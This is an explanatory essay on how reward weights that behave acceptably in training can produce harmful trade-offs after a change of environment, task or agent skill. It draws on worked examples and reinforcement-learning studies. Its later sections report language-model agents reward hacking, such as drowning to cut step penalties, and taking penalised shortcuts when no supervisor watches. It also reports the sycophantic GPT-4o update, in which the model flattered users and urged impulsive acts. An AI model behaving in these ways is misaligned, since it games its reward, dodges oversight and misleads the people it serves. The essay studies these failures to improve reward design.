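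These exchange rates describe the trained model, not its reward. Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating a reward model with a language model's own values. They suspect that larger models have similar utilities because they learned from overlapping text in pre-training, which comes before any reward based on human ratings. GPT-4o's answers therefore don't show that anyone rewarded it for valuing one nationality over another. To find out, we would have to score suitable answers with the reward model.

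The exchange rates also depend on the slope of the fitted curve. If two goods have the same slope a and intercepts b₁ and b₂, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). When the intercepts differ by 0.23, a slope of 1 gives a rate of about 1.3, while a slope of 0.1 gives a rate of about 10. So if a model's answers depend little on the numbers in the question, a slight preference for one country can look like a very lopsided valuation of lives.

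Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested what happens when the model can give a neutral answer. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. This makes it hard to treat the forced choices as a settled ranking of lives. But it doesn't prove that the model would treat people equally when it has to decide, since developers may have trained it to answer such questions neutrally. Khan and colleagues also averaged the ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they did not directly recalculate the tenfold rate.

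A model's exchange rates can change with the task, even when the model has to choose between outcomes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the exchange rates varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for money against human life it was 1.89 times. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or behaviour above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other contexts.

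Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero. This ratio can change sharply when the second utility is close to zero, so the median is more informative than their extreme cases, some of which exceed a hundredfold. Their rates are not directly comparable with the numbers of lives in *Utility Engineering*. Still, if a rate can double when the model writes a different kind of text, a measurement in one context is weak evidence about the rate in another.

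It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models made consistent choices, with fitted utilities predicting 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was the best submitted. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after simply urging the model to do well won 76.8%, so the judges, also language models, could detect differences in quality.

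But that experiment measured effort. A model deciding which of two patients gets an ambulance chooses between the outcomes directly, so a preference that has no effect on its translations could still affect that decision.

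## How a change of conditions makes an acceptable weight harmful

A hypothetical courier robot earns a reward of 1 for each minute it saves on a delivery round and loses w for each item it breaks, so w is the number of saved minutes that offset one broken item. The robot trains at a site with three routes, and its owners later move it to a site with two different routes. The table lists the minutes each route saves, the average number of items the robot breaks there, and the reward under three weights, with the highest reward at each site in bold.

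| Site | Route | Minutes saved | Items broken | w = 10 | w = 20 | w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | Ramp | 10 | 0.2 | **8** | **6** | **4** |
| Training | Stairs | 15 | 1 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| New | Walkway | 8 | 0.1 | 7 | 6 | **5** |
| New | Yard | 60 | 2.5 | **35** | **10** | −15 |

The ramp beats the corridor when 10 − 0.2w > 0, which means w is below 50. It beats the stairs when 10 − 0.2w > 15 − w, which means w is above 6.25. A well-trained robot therefore takes the ramp under every weight between 6.25 and 50. At the new site, the yard beats the walkway when 60 − 2.5w > 8 − 0.1w, which means w is below about 21.7. A robot that learns the best route there takes the yard if the weight is 20 and the walkway if it is 30, although both weights led to the same behaviour in training.

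### Trades at untested prices

We can compare any two routes by the minutes the faster one saves per extra broken item. Switching from the corridor to the ramp saves 10 minutes for 0.2 items, a ratio of 50. Switching from the ramp to the stairs saves 5 minutes for 0.8 items, a ratio of 6.25. The robot switches to the faster route when the ratio is above its weight, so its behaviour in training shows only that the weight is between 6.25 and 50. The yard's ratio of 21.7 falls inside that range, so whether the robot takes the yard depends on which of these weights the designer chose. If the yard saved only 20 minutes, its ratio would be 5 and the robot would refuse it under every weight in the range. If it saved 140 minutes, the ratio would be 55 and the robot would take it under all of them.

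Suppose the company's own rate, w*, is 30 and the designer chose 20, so both rates favour the ramp in training. At the new site the robot takes the yard because its reward is 10 instead of 6, but its true utility is −15 instead of 5. In general, a wrongly accepted trade loses

(w* − q) × Δb

where q is the price of the trade and Δb is the number of extra items broken. Here that is (30 − 21.7) × 2.4, or about 20 minutes per round. The same error in the weight cost nothing in training, and it would cost little at a site where the wrongly accepted trades were small.

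This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a training site has finitely many routes and one is strictly best, it stays best over a range of weights around the original. For any two weights in that range, a new site can have a pair of routes whose trade-off ratio falls between them, so the two weights favor different routes. More training routes can narrow the range, but they can't reduce it to a single value as long as one route is strictly best.

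A designer who chooses weights by trial and error compares them only on the trade-offs that come up in training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues describe this as a possible form of overfitting, in which the designer improves the reward for the test context and then uses it in contexts where nobody knows its effects.

A change of conditions may also leave the reward usable. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes a method that learned a reward for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The same reward still produced a policy that performed well when random wind was added to the simulation. Wind changes how the craft has to steer, but perhaps it adds no new way to raise the total reward by giving up one objective for another. This is one change to one simulated task, so it is only evidence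 that rewards can survive a shift.

### Costs that rise faster than the count

So far, the company's rate has been constant. Suppose instead that an average of b broken items per round costs the company

C(b) = 20b + 30b²

minutes, because customers forgive an occasional breakage but leave if it keeps happening. The slope of this curve, 20 + 60b, is the cost per item of a small increase in breakage. It equals 20 when b is zero, so a designer who asks how much a very rare breakage costs will get the answer 20 and may use it as the weight.

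The weight works well on the ramp, where the weighted sum subtracts 4 minutes for 0.2 broken items and the true loss is 5.2. In the yard, it subtracts only 50 minutes for 2.5 broken items, while the true loss is 237.5. The robot takes the yard for a reward of 10, but the yard's true utility is −177.5, compared with 5.7 for the walkway. The designer measured the weight correctly, but only for small amounts of breakage.

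With these routes, a larger constant weight of 30 leads to the right choice at both sites, but no constant weight does if the yard saves 130 minutes. The yard's true utility is still negative, at −107.5, so the robot should avoid it, which it does only if w is above 122/2.4, or about 50.8. In training, the ramp is truly worth 4.8 minutes more than the corridor, so the robot should take it, which it does only if w is below 50.

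Some official prices for risk apply only to small risks. One is the value of a statistical life, which puts a price on reductions in the risk of death and which Knox and colleagues suggest for driving rewards. At the US figure of $11.6 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for one person is worth $11.60. At the same rate, a 10% risk of death would be worth $1.16 million, but few people would accept that risk for that sum. A weight based on the official figure could therefore suit ordinary traffic but be much too low in an emergency where the car has to choose between large risks.

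Benefits can have the same problem. Knox and colleagues compare two ride services. One always stops exactly halfway to the destination, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the proportion of the route completed gives both an average of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the second service for their own commutes. Changing the weight on progress can't separate the two because both make the same average progress. Knox and colleagues also note that success may require meeting several conditions at once, such as reaching the destination without a collision, which a sum of separate terms doesn't capture.

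### Rates that depend on the situation

The right exchange rate may also differ from one moment to the next. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, trained a two-wheeled robot that has to drive around obstacles without falling over. It balances and steers with the same two wheels, so a manoeuvre that brings it closer to the goal can also tip it over. Their reward is

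r = β·r_bal + (1 − β)·r_nav + r_safe

where r_bal rewards balance, r_nav rewards progress and obstacle avoidance, and r_safe penalises excessive speed and risky acceleration. The weight β equals 2|θ|/π, with a maximum of 1, where θ is the robot's forward or backward tilt in radians. When the robot is upright, β is 0 and only navigation counts between the first two terms. At a tilt of 45 degrees, balance and navigation have equal weight.

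Huang and colleagues also measured each objective's gradient during training, which gives the direction and size of the change to the policy that would improve that objective fastest. Before weighting, the average balance gradient was 36.4 times as large as the average navigation gradient in the third of training updates with the least tilt, and 1.2 and 1.3 times as large in the other two thirds. So if the designer fixed β at a value that gave the two objectives similar influence when the robot was tilting, balance would dominate when it was almost upright, and the robot might barely drive anywhere. The gradients also pointed in conflicting directions in about 30% of updates.

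With the variable weight, the robot reached its goal in 98% of runs on a fixed map and 95% on the hardest random map. Under the same penalties, a version that adjusted one weight between episodes, but used the same weight in every state, ran out of time in every evaluation run on both maps. This is some evidence for a weight that varies with tilt, but the comparison doesn't include a plain constant weight, so it doesn't show that every constant would fail. On average, the trained robot's largest tilt in a run was 0.14 radians, about 8 degrees, which gives a β of only 0.09. A small constant might therefore come close to the variable weight in most states the trained robot encounters.

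It is also unclear whether the owners' preferences change with the tilt. They may just want a robot that arrives without falling over, in which case the variable weight is mainly a way to help it learn.

### Longer tasks and repeated rewards

Penalties at every step can add up to more than the penalty for a single event, as with the roundabout reward, where ten seconds of standing still loses as much as a crash. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step, gains 10 at its goal and loses 50 if it drives into an open lift shaft, which destroys it and ends the run. The shaft is next to the starting point. If the goal is 30 steps away, finishing gives −30 + 10 = −20, which is better than −50. If the goal is 80 steps away, finishing gives −70, so driving into the shaft gives the higher reward.

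With a penalty of 50, the two options are equal at 60 steps. A designer who tests only 30-step tasks would see the robot avoid the shaft under any penalty above 20, and might think 50 leaves a comfortable margin. In the 80-step task, the penalty has to be above 70 to keep the robot out of the shaft. The exchange rate between steps and destroyed robots is the same in both tasks, but in the longer one, avoiding the shaft takes enough extra steps to outweigh a penalty of 50.

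Discounting can delay or prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.99, the break-even length rises to about 78 steps. With a factor of 0.98, future step penalties can never total more than 50, so driving into the shaft at once never scores better than finishing. A designer who changes the discount factor for an unrelated reason, such as faster learning, could therefore make the robot destroy itself on long tasks.

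A bonus weight that works when the agent earns the bonus once per success can reduce performance when the agent can collect it repeatedly. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* tested simulated arm movements in tasks that included pressing coloured buttons and tracking a moving target. In the button task, the arm earned a bonus once for each correct press. With no penalty for effort, every tested bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate. In the tracking task, the arm could earn the bonus at every time step, and a weight of 8 made it less accurate than smaller weights did.

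A designer who chose a weight of 8 for the button task would have had no reason to doubt it until the arm had to track something. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too large because it accumulated over the run. The only harm here is lost accuracy, and a weight between 0.5 and 1 worked in both tasks, so the designer could have found one by testing on both.

### Sudden switches

A small change in conditions can also cause a large change in behaviour. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which changing the weight slightly moves the best solution from one extreme to the other. We can adapt it by holding the weight fixed and changing the conditions. Let an agent choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise

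L(x) = k·cos x + 1.1·sin x

Here sin x is how much the agent violates a safety rule, and the designer has fixed its weight at 1.1. The amount of work left undone is cos x, and k is the loss from leaving all of it undone. As x increases, the agent does more work but violates the rule more. A busy season might raise k without anyone changing the reward.

The second derivative of L is −L, which is negative over the whole range, so the curve bends downward and its minimum is at one end. The table compares the two ends with the midpoint.

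| k | L at x = 0 (no violation) | L at x = π/4 | L at x = π/2 (full violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | **1.00** | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.63 | **1.10** |

The agent follows the rule completely at k = 1 and violates it as much as it can at k = 1.2. Compliance stays complete until the switch at k = 1.1, so somebody watching for a gradual rise in violations would get no warning.

The jump comes from the shape of the trade-off. In a different task, x again runs from no violation to the full violation, but the undone work is 1 − sin x and the violation is 1 − cos x. An agent that minimises k(1 − sin x) + 1.1(1 − cos x) chooses the x where tan x = k/1.1, so raising k from 1 to 1.2 increases the violation from 0.26 to 0.32. The agent stops partway because the first bit of violation gets a lot of work done and later bits get less done. In the task with the jump, the first bit gets almost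 no work done and the last bit gets the most done, so the agent commits either the full violation or none.

Letting the agent randomise doesn't remove the switch. If it follows the rule on some days and breaks it fully on others, its average L lies between the values for always following the rule and always breaking it fully, so one of those two is still best unless they tie.

*Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that weighted sums are known to produce well-behaved trade-offs as designers tune the weights. To get a harder test, its researchers changed a simulated cancer treatment so that one penalty applied only after a cell count had changed by more than a threshold. The second task above does show a well-behaved trade-off, but a weighted sum doesn't guarantee one. The courier's reward is also a plain weighted sum, and the average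 number of broken items jumps from 0.1 to 2.5 as w falls below 21.7, because the new site has no route in between.

The training algorithm can also make behaviour change more abruptly as the weight changes. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained simulated agents with penalties for entering lava and for battery use, and tried lava weights from 0 to 1. When the weighted rewards were added together in the usual way, even the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. A designer who sees an agent trained this way avoid lava therefore learns little about whether the weight is 0.01 or 1.

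The researchers then tried combining the objectives later, after calculating each one's advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the average attempt. This gave smoother control over the lava visits, so the abruptness came partly from the method and not just from the lava. A designer who switches methods can therefore change how the agent behaves without changing the stated weights.

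### More skilled agents

The agent can change while the environment and the reward stay the same. Knox and colleagues remark that the effective weight on collisions would generally have to rise as a car gets better at driving. We can explain this with the equation for the indifference point. Let a successful trip return 100, a crashed trip −C and a parked car 0. Driving beats parking when

100p − C(1 − p) > 0

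where p is the probability of a successful trip. This gives an upper limit on C of 100p/(1 − p).

| Probability of a successful trip | Largest C at which driving still beats parking |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 9,900 |
| 0.9999 | 999,900 |

A car that is still learning and crashes on half its trips stays parked if C is above 100, so a designer who wants it to practise has to keep C low. A car that crashes once in 10,000 trips would keep driving even if C were 999,000.

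Suppose the designer leaves C just below 100 as the car improves. The car can now drive carefully, succeeding on 99.99% of trips with a return of 100 for each success, or hurry, succeeding on 99% with a return of 105. The expected return is about 99.98 for careful driving and 102.95 for hurrying, so the car hurries and crashes a hundred times as often as it would if it drove carefully. It would drive carefully only if C were above 400, but with C that high, the beginner would never have left the parking space.

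A crash harms people just as much when the driver is unskilled, so Knox and colleagues want any lenient crash penalty to be temporary. They also suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to choose the reward. If so, the final agent drives better than any the designer watched while choosing the weights.

Greater skill can also add options. Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, so a more capable agent is like a courier with more routes available at the same site. A clumsy robot might be unable to cross the yard, so its designer would not learn whether the weight was high enough to keep a more agile robot out of the yard.

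In a traffic simulation where the penalty on lane changes was too small, the model's behaviour changed sharply at a certain model size, rather than just getting steadily worse on the true reward as size increased. The other three wrong weights produced no such sharp change.

Pan and colleagues also tested simple detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On two traffic tasks with wrong weights, the best detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 81% of the time on one task and 89% on the other. Each test had only 10 or 12 policies, and these detectors require a trusted policy to already exist.

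Whether a weight works can depend as much on the algorithm's settings as on skill. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tested fixed weights while varying the step size of a method that steers a robot towards requested routes. A weight of 1 worked best at a step size of 8, but its success rate dropped to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step size but performed worse at the smallest.

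In a separate test, very large weights seemed to restore success, but only because the robot had stopped following the requested preference. A designer who looked only at the success rate would have approved of those weights. The paper's method didn't have a significantly higher average success rate than the best fixed weight, so its advantage is mainly that it needs less retuning.

### What a better constant weight could fix

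If the true utility is a weighted sum of the same objectives and the designer uses the right weights, the reward ranks every outcome correctly. New routes, longer tasks and more skilled agents can then change what the agent does, but they can't make it prefer a worse outcome. The harms in the original courier example and the skilled car example therefore require a wrong weight. So does the harm in the lift shaft example, if people would accept losing a robot to save some large number of steps. If they wouldn't accept that for any number of steps, no finite penalty is enough for all tasks, though a large one is enough when tasks have a maximum length.

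A weight that suits one site can also be wrong for another, as when somebody reuses a hydropower reservoir's reward at a reservoir that protects a city from floods. Each site has a suitable constant weight, but no single weight suits both. Knox and colleagues raise this problem for cars, because values and driving culture differ between regions. They suggest separate rewards or a single reward that takes the context as an input.

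A sudden switch isn't harmful in itself. If a full violation really does 1.1 units of harm and the undone work does 1.2, violating the rule is the better choice. If the weight should have been 2, the switch makes a modest error in the weight very harmful. But if the rule is a limit, for example that sin x must stay at or below 0.5, the best allowed choice is x = π/6. No weight makes the agent choose it, as Ramirez and colleagues prove for the original example. A large enough weight would make the agent stop at x = 0, which respects the limit but leaves more work undone than necessary.

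No constant weight can represent a cost that rises faster than the count once the agent faces both small and large amounts. Nor can a constant weight represent preferences that really depend on the situation. Even then, a designer can often prevent the harm by accepting some waste. With a weight of 60, the courier would avoid the yard that saves 130 minutes, but it would also take the corridor at the training site, where the company would have preferred the ramp.

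## Evidence from experiments and deployed systems

A direct test of the argument about hidden weights would start with a reward whose weights a designer kept because the agent behaved well in training. It would then keep that reward fixed, change the environment or task, and measure the effect on true utility. Few studies do all of this. The Lavaland experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* comes close, but the designer left out the terrain that causes the problem. Other studies change the agent, the learning algorithm or the reward itself, so each bears on only part of the argument.

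### Different weights for different ground

In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) trained agents on six tasks: a spacecraft landing, three simulated robot control tasks, the video game Super Mario Bros. and a grid maze with lava. After every episode, they randomly changed features of the environment such as gravity, friction, body mass or layout. They tested eight multi-objective algorithms, which learn a range of policies with different trade-offs, using five random seeds each. Some algorithms could not run on every task. For comparison, they trained SAC, a standard single-objective algorithm, on one fixed scalar reward per task.

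The result that matters most here comes from the Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Its scalar reward is

r = 1.5v + 0.001c + h

where v is forward speed, c is the control cost (a negative number that grows with effort) and h is a bonus for not falling. One unit of speed therefore offsets 1,500 units of control cost. The multi-objective agents instead learned from separate rewards for forward speed, torso height and control cost.

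The team tested the Hopper in six versions: the default, a light body, a heavy body, loose joints, a slippery floor with a tenth of the usual friction, and a hard version that combined a slippery floor, loose joints and badly distributed weight. For each version, they sampled policies from each multi-objective algorithm and recorded the best score under SAC's own reward. They also recorded SAC's best score over the same number of runs. Several multi-objective algorithms beat SAC by large margins in all six versions. In many of the other tasks, the leading multi-objective algorithms beat or roughly matched SAC.

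The table gives the weights behind the best-scoring runs of one multi-objective algorithm in three versions.

| Version | Forward speed | Torso height | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Slippery | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

On default ground, the robot leaned forward and covered more distance. On the slippery floor, where leaning is dangerous, it stayed upright. In the hard version, it avoided abrupt movements. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to an emphasis on torso height and on minimising control cost, but the weight on height was lower than on the slippery floor, and the big change was in control cost. SAC learned one way of moving for all six versions and failed in the harsher ones. The team concludes that there may be no single way of combining the objectives that works best in every environment, even when the goal is still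 to move forward.

### What the Hopper result supports

This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the team judged every agent with one fixed scalar reward. If that reward can identify the best behaviour on default, slippery and hard ground, it didn't cause the failure. No policy can score higher on SAC's reward than the policy that is optimal for it, so SAC lost because it didn't find that policy. SAC could in principle have adapted to the floor, since the team let agents see their last two states and actions to infer how the environment behaved.

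The experiment therefore shows that the best weights for learning can vary with the environment. Torso height isn't in SAC's reward, but rewarding it probably helped the robot stay up, which raised its score on the reward it was judged on. A team could fix the exchange rates that describe what it wants and still train with other weights. This bears indirectly on the hidden-weight argument, because a designer who tunes one formula until the agent learns well may end up with weights that suit learning but are a poor guide to acceptable trade-offs.

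The multi-objective agents also had an advantage because they were selected after testing. The team could try policies with many different weights on the simulated slippery floor, where falls do no harm, and keep the best, while all of SAC's runs were trained with the same weights. Outside the simulator, an operator would have to know that the floor was slippery and which weights suit it, or try several and accept some falls.

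The Hopper was also tested only within its training range. Where possible, the team chose test settings from the edges of the training ranges. One stage of Super Mario Bros. was an exception, because the team kept it out of training. It looked similar to stages the agents had trained on, but their performance on it was negligible.

The multi-objective agents also generalised poorly by the team's main measure. For each test environment, the team built a reference Pareto front, mostly from specialist agents trained only in that environment, and rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1. The score is the volume of outcomes that the agent's front dominates, divided by the volume the reference front dominates. A score of 1 means the agent matched the reference. The best algorithm for each task scored as follows, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

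| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing | 0.66 |
| Hopper | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Lava maze | 0.37 |
| Cheetah robot | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

Training took so long that the researchers could tune the algorithms only lightly, so these scores are a baseline and better-tuned versions might do well. But one cause they identify for the low scores is worrying for safety. Several algorithms keep an archive of policies and discard any policy that another one dominates. When environments vary, a policy that scores highly in an easy environment can push out the one that would have been best in a hard environment. The archive may then lack a good policy for the hard conditions, where the operator most needs one.

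The team also tested agents in the lava maze under three weightings of lava against time. A specialist trained in that maze took the best route under each weighting, while an agent trained across many mazes mostly wandered. So separate rewards and adjustable weights don't guarantee that an agent will follow the weights it is given.

A detail from the humanoid task fits the premise that many weights can pass the same test. The usual reward gives staying upright a weight of 5. Teoh and colleagues lowered it to 2 because this term dominated the other objectives, then checked that SAC still converged as before on the original task. This routine adjustment changed the exchange rate between speed and staying upright by a factor of at least two.

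### A reward that worked only when the food was close

An older study by Booth and colleagues is a better test of changed conditions. They asked 30 experts to design rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent, and 53% of the rewards did not express the task. To pass, a reward had to work in all 12 possible placements of food and water, and the results differed sharply between placements.

The agent's aim was to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food and water were in different corners of a small grid with some walls, and the program placed them at random each time an expert trained a new agent. Experts defined the reward by setting four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as many steps as possible. This check doesn't depend on how well any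 agent learned, so any failure is due to the reward.

With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. Fourteen rewards passed in every placement, so these must be the same 14. The other 11 rewards that passed with adjacent corners (44% of the 25) failed when only the locations of the food and water changed.

One of the 11 was this reward:

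| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Fed** | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The reward is almost a weighted sum. Being fed and not being thirsty each add 0.5 or 0.55, so one step without thirst makes up for about one step of hunger. The true measure gives thirst no weight, and thirst matters only because a thirsty agent cannot eat.

A rough calculation, without discounting, shows why distance matters. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.5 per step. If it reaches the food without getting thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps on average, because it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. It earns 0.5 more per step while eating than it would at the water, so it gains about 5 from the meal. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, losing 0.55 per step relative to staying.

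In the smaller of the two grids, the food was 3 steps away in the easiest placement and 9 in the hardest. At 3 steps, the agent arrives without thirst 73% of the time, and the average attempt, including those where it has to turn back, gains about 3.6 and loses about 1.5. At 9 steps, it arrives without thirst only 39% of the time, and the average attempt gains about 1.9 and loses about 3.4, so the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry.

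This is close to the pattern that the hidden-weight argument describes. The reward contains a bad exchange rate that does no harm in one environment but becomes harmful when the walk is longer, much as happened with a longer task for the robot beside the lift shaft. The match isn't perfect, because the experts knew that placements varied and may have tested some hard ones, so we can't say that each of the 11 saw a good result and stopped. They also had only an hour, with a $10 bonus for the best agents. The designer of a real product would have more time and money, but would probably also face a harder problem than a grid of at most 36 squares.

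### Weights that suited one learning algorithm

Trial and error can also fit a reward to the way an agent learns. To measure this, Booth and colleagues built 5,196 rewards for the same task by choosing each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, leaving out obviously wrong combinations. They trained ten agents on each reward, ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed, then changed a setting and ranked them again.

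They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11. So a reward's rank under one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank under the other. One reward gave −1 in every state except when the agent was fed and not thirsty, which earned 0.1. In 1,000 repetitions, agents trained on it averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps over all of training with the higher discount factor, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with the lower one.

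Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The team compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards, all of which expressed the task correctly in the easy placements. Across the six pairs of algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

The experts seem to have run into the same problem. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy placements. Of these, 15 had dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

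I would put less weight on these numbers than on the results for different placements of food and water. In many cases the agent probably failed to learn, rather than learning well and then accepting a harmful trade. Some of the 5,196 rewards also don't express the task properly, and changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. Still, the results make good behaviour weaker evidence of good weights, because the behaviour may depend on a learning rate that nobody plans to keep.

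Almost all the experts (97%) added extra reward terms or penalties to speed up learning, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. This would also deal with the difficulty in the Hopper experiment. Knox, a co-author, has since used the finding in his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, which covers trial-and-error design as its own source of misalignment, alongside discounting and the extra terms that designers add to help learning.

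### Wrong weights and stronger agents

Pan and colleagues kept flawed rewards fixed and changed the agents, varying the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In the overall tally, only one of the four wrong weights, the penalty on lane changes, lowered the true reward. Too small a penalty for acceleration in traffic and too little weight on health in an epidemic did not. The other five flawed rewards measured the wrong thing or measured it in too narrow an area, and four of them lowered the true reward.

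This suggests that wrong weights are less dangerous than wrong measures, but the count depends on how we distinguish the two. In the epidemic task, another flawed reward included infections and the severity of social distancing but ignored the political cost of restrictions. The researchers classify this as using the wrong objectives, though we could equally call it a weight of zero on political cost. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before any visible signs of infection, which kept infections and average restrictions low but could provoke public unrest.

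The blood glucose task is similar. The flawed reward counted only a patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of hospital visits and insulin. At the prices the team used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit is worth about 4,200 units. Larger models reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. If we count both of these flaws as weights of zero, wrong weights lowered the true reward in three cases out of six instead of one out of four. (A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger model's treatment, so whether there was any harm depends on whose true utility we use.)

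The team's test of detectors for bad policies gives another reason not to rely too heavily on the one-in-four figure. The test includes both of the traffic tasks with wrong weights, and one of the researchers labelled 7 of 10 policies as problematic in one task and 9 of 12 in the other. The labels compare policies with each other and leave out ambiguous cases, so they don't contradict the figure, but they suggest that a wrong weight can produce many poor policies without a steady decline as models grow.

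In nearly all the tasks, the flawed reward and the true reward were positively correlated across runs of the same policy, even for fully trained agents. The obvious check of comparing the two on a sample of behaviour would therefore not have revealed the flaw. The correlation was somewhat lower after training than near the start, which makes sense because training pushes the policy towards behaviour on which the two rewards differ.

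Most of these experiments provide little evidence about new environments. The closest to a change of conditions was in the epidemic task, where the team gave the agent better information about infections by raising the rate of random testing in the population. The agent earned about the same flawed reward, while the true reward fell slightly. In a traffic task, letting the agent control acceleration more finely had a similar effect. In both cases the reward function stayed the same and the agent became better able to exploit it. The results therefore support the claim that capable optimisers make the trade-offs a reward favours, but they don't show that those trade-offs were missing from training.

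### Ending the episode in the water

The agents in that 2022 study were small networks, each built for one task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran a related experiment with language models. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text, so that a model reads a map made of characters and chooses a move. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the environments.

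In one of these, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Each step lowers the reward by 1, and reaching the goal or entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water, because an agent that drowns quickly collects fewer step penalties than one that wanders. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If no attempt reaches the goal, a quick drowning can score above that average and be reinforced.

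This resembles the robot that chose the lift shaft over a long walk, except that the robot's goal was so far away that destroying itself gave the highest reward. On the island, reaching the goal scored much better than drowning. In one training run, the largest model learned to reach the goal and came close to the maximum score. Other runs at that size did not do so reliably, and the 7-billion-parameter model still went into the water.

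Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the models behaved this way because they mistook water for the goal, perhaps because both end the episode, and settled on this before exploring enough to find the real goal. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference. The reward ranked the outcomes correctly, but the models hadn't learned how to reach the best one. If a designer tests only capable agents, the way the reward weighs extra steps against drowning may never matter. It matters when an agent can't find the goal, which could happen in a new environment, though this experiment didn't test that.

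The suite includes an environment where the agent has to get past lava and the layout changes between training and testing. The trained models did well at every size. Larger models with no training on the task did badly, and three of the four scored below −30, when the maximum was about 40. In one failed run, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini misread the map and misidentified its position as lined up with a safe gap when lava was directly above it. Because the Model misread the map, the failure is not evidence of how it would trade safety against speed.

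Another environment is a closer example of a hidden trade-off weight. The agent can take a short route across a penalised square, but it loses reward for doing so only when a supervisor is present. In effect, the reward gives the violation zero weight when the supervisor is absent. The hidden safety score subtracts the penalty every time. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a safety score of about 25. The models were trained with and without the supervisor, though, so they were learning that the reward did not penalise unsupervised shortcuts.

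### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Deployed systems are harder to interpret because several things usually change at once, and the failure may not involve trade-off weights. For example, Pan and colleagues cite earlier work on YouTube, where optimising for watch time harmed user satisfaction. The main problem there was that watch time is a poor measure of what users want.

The best-documented case that involves weights is an update to GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for mental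 health.

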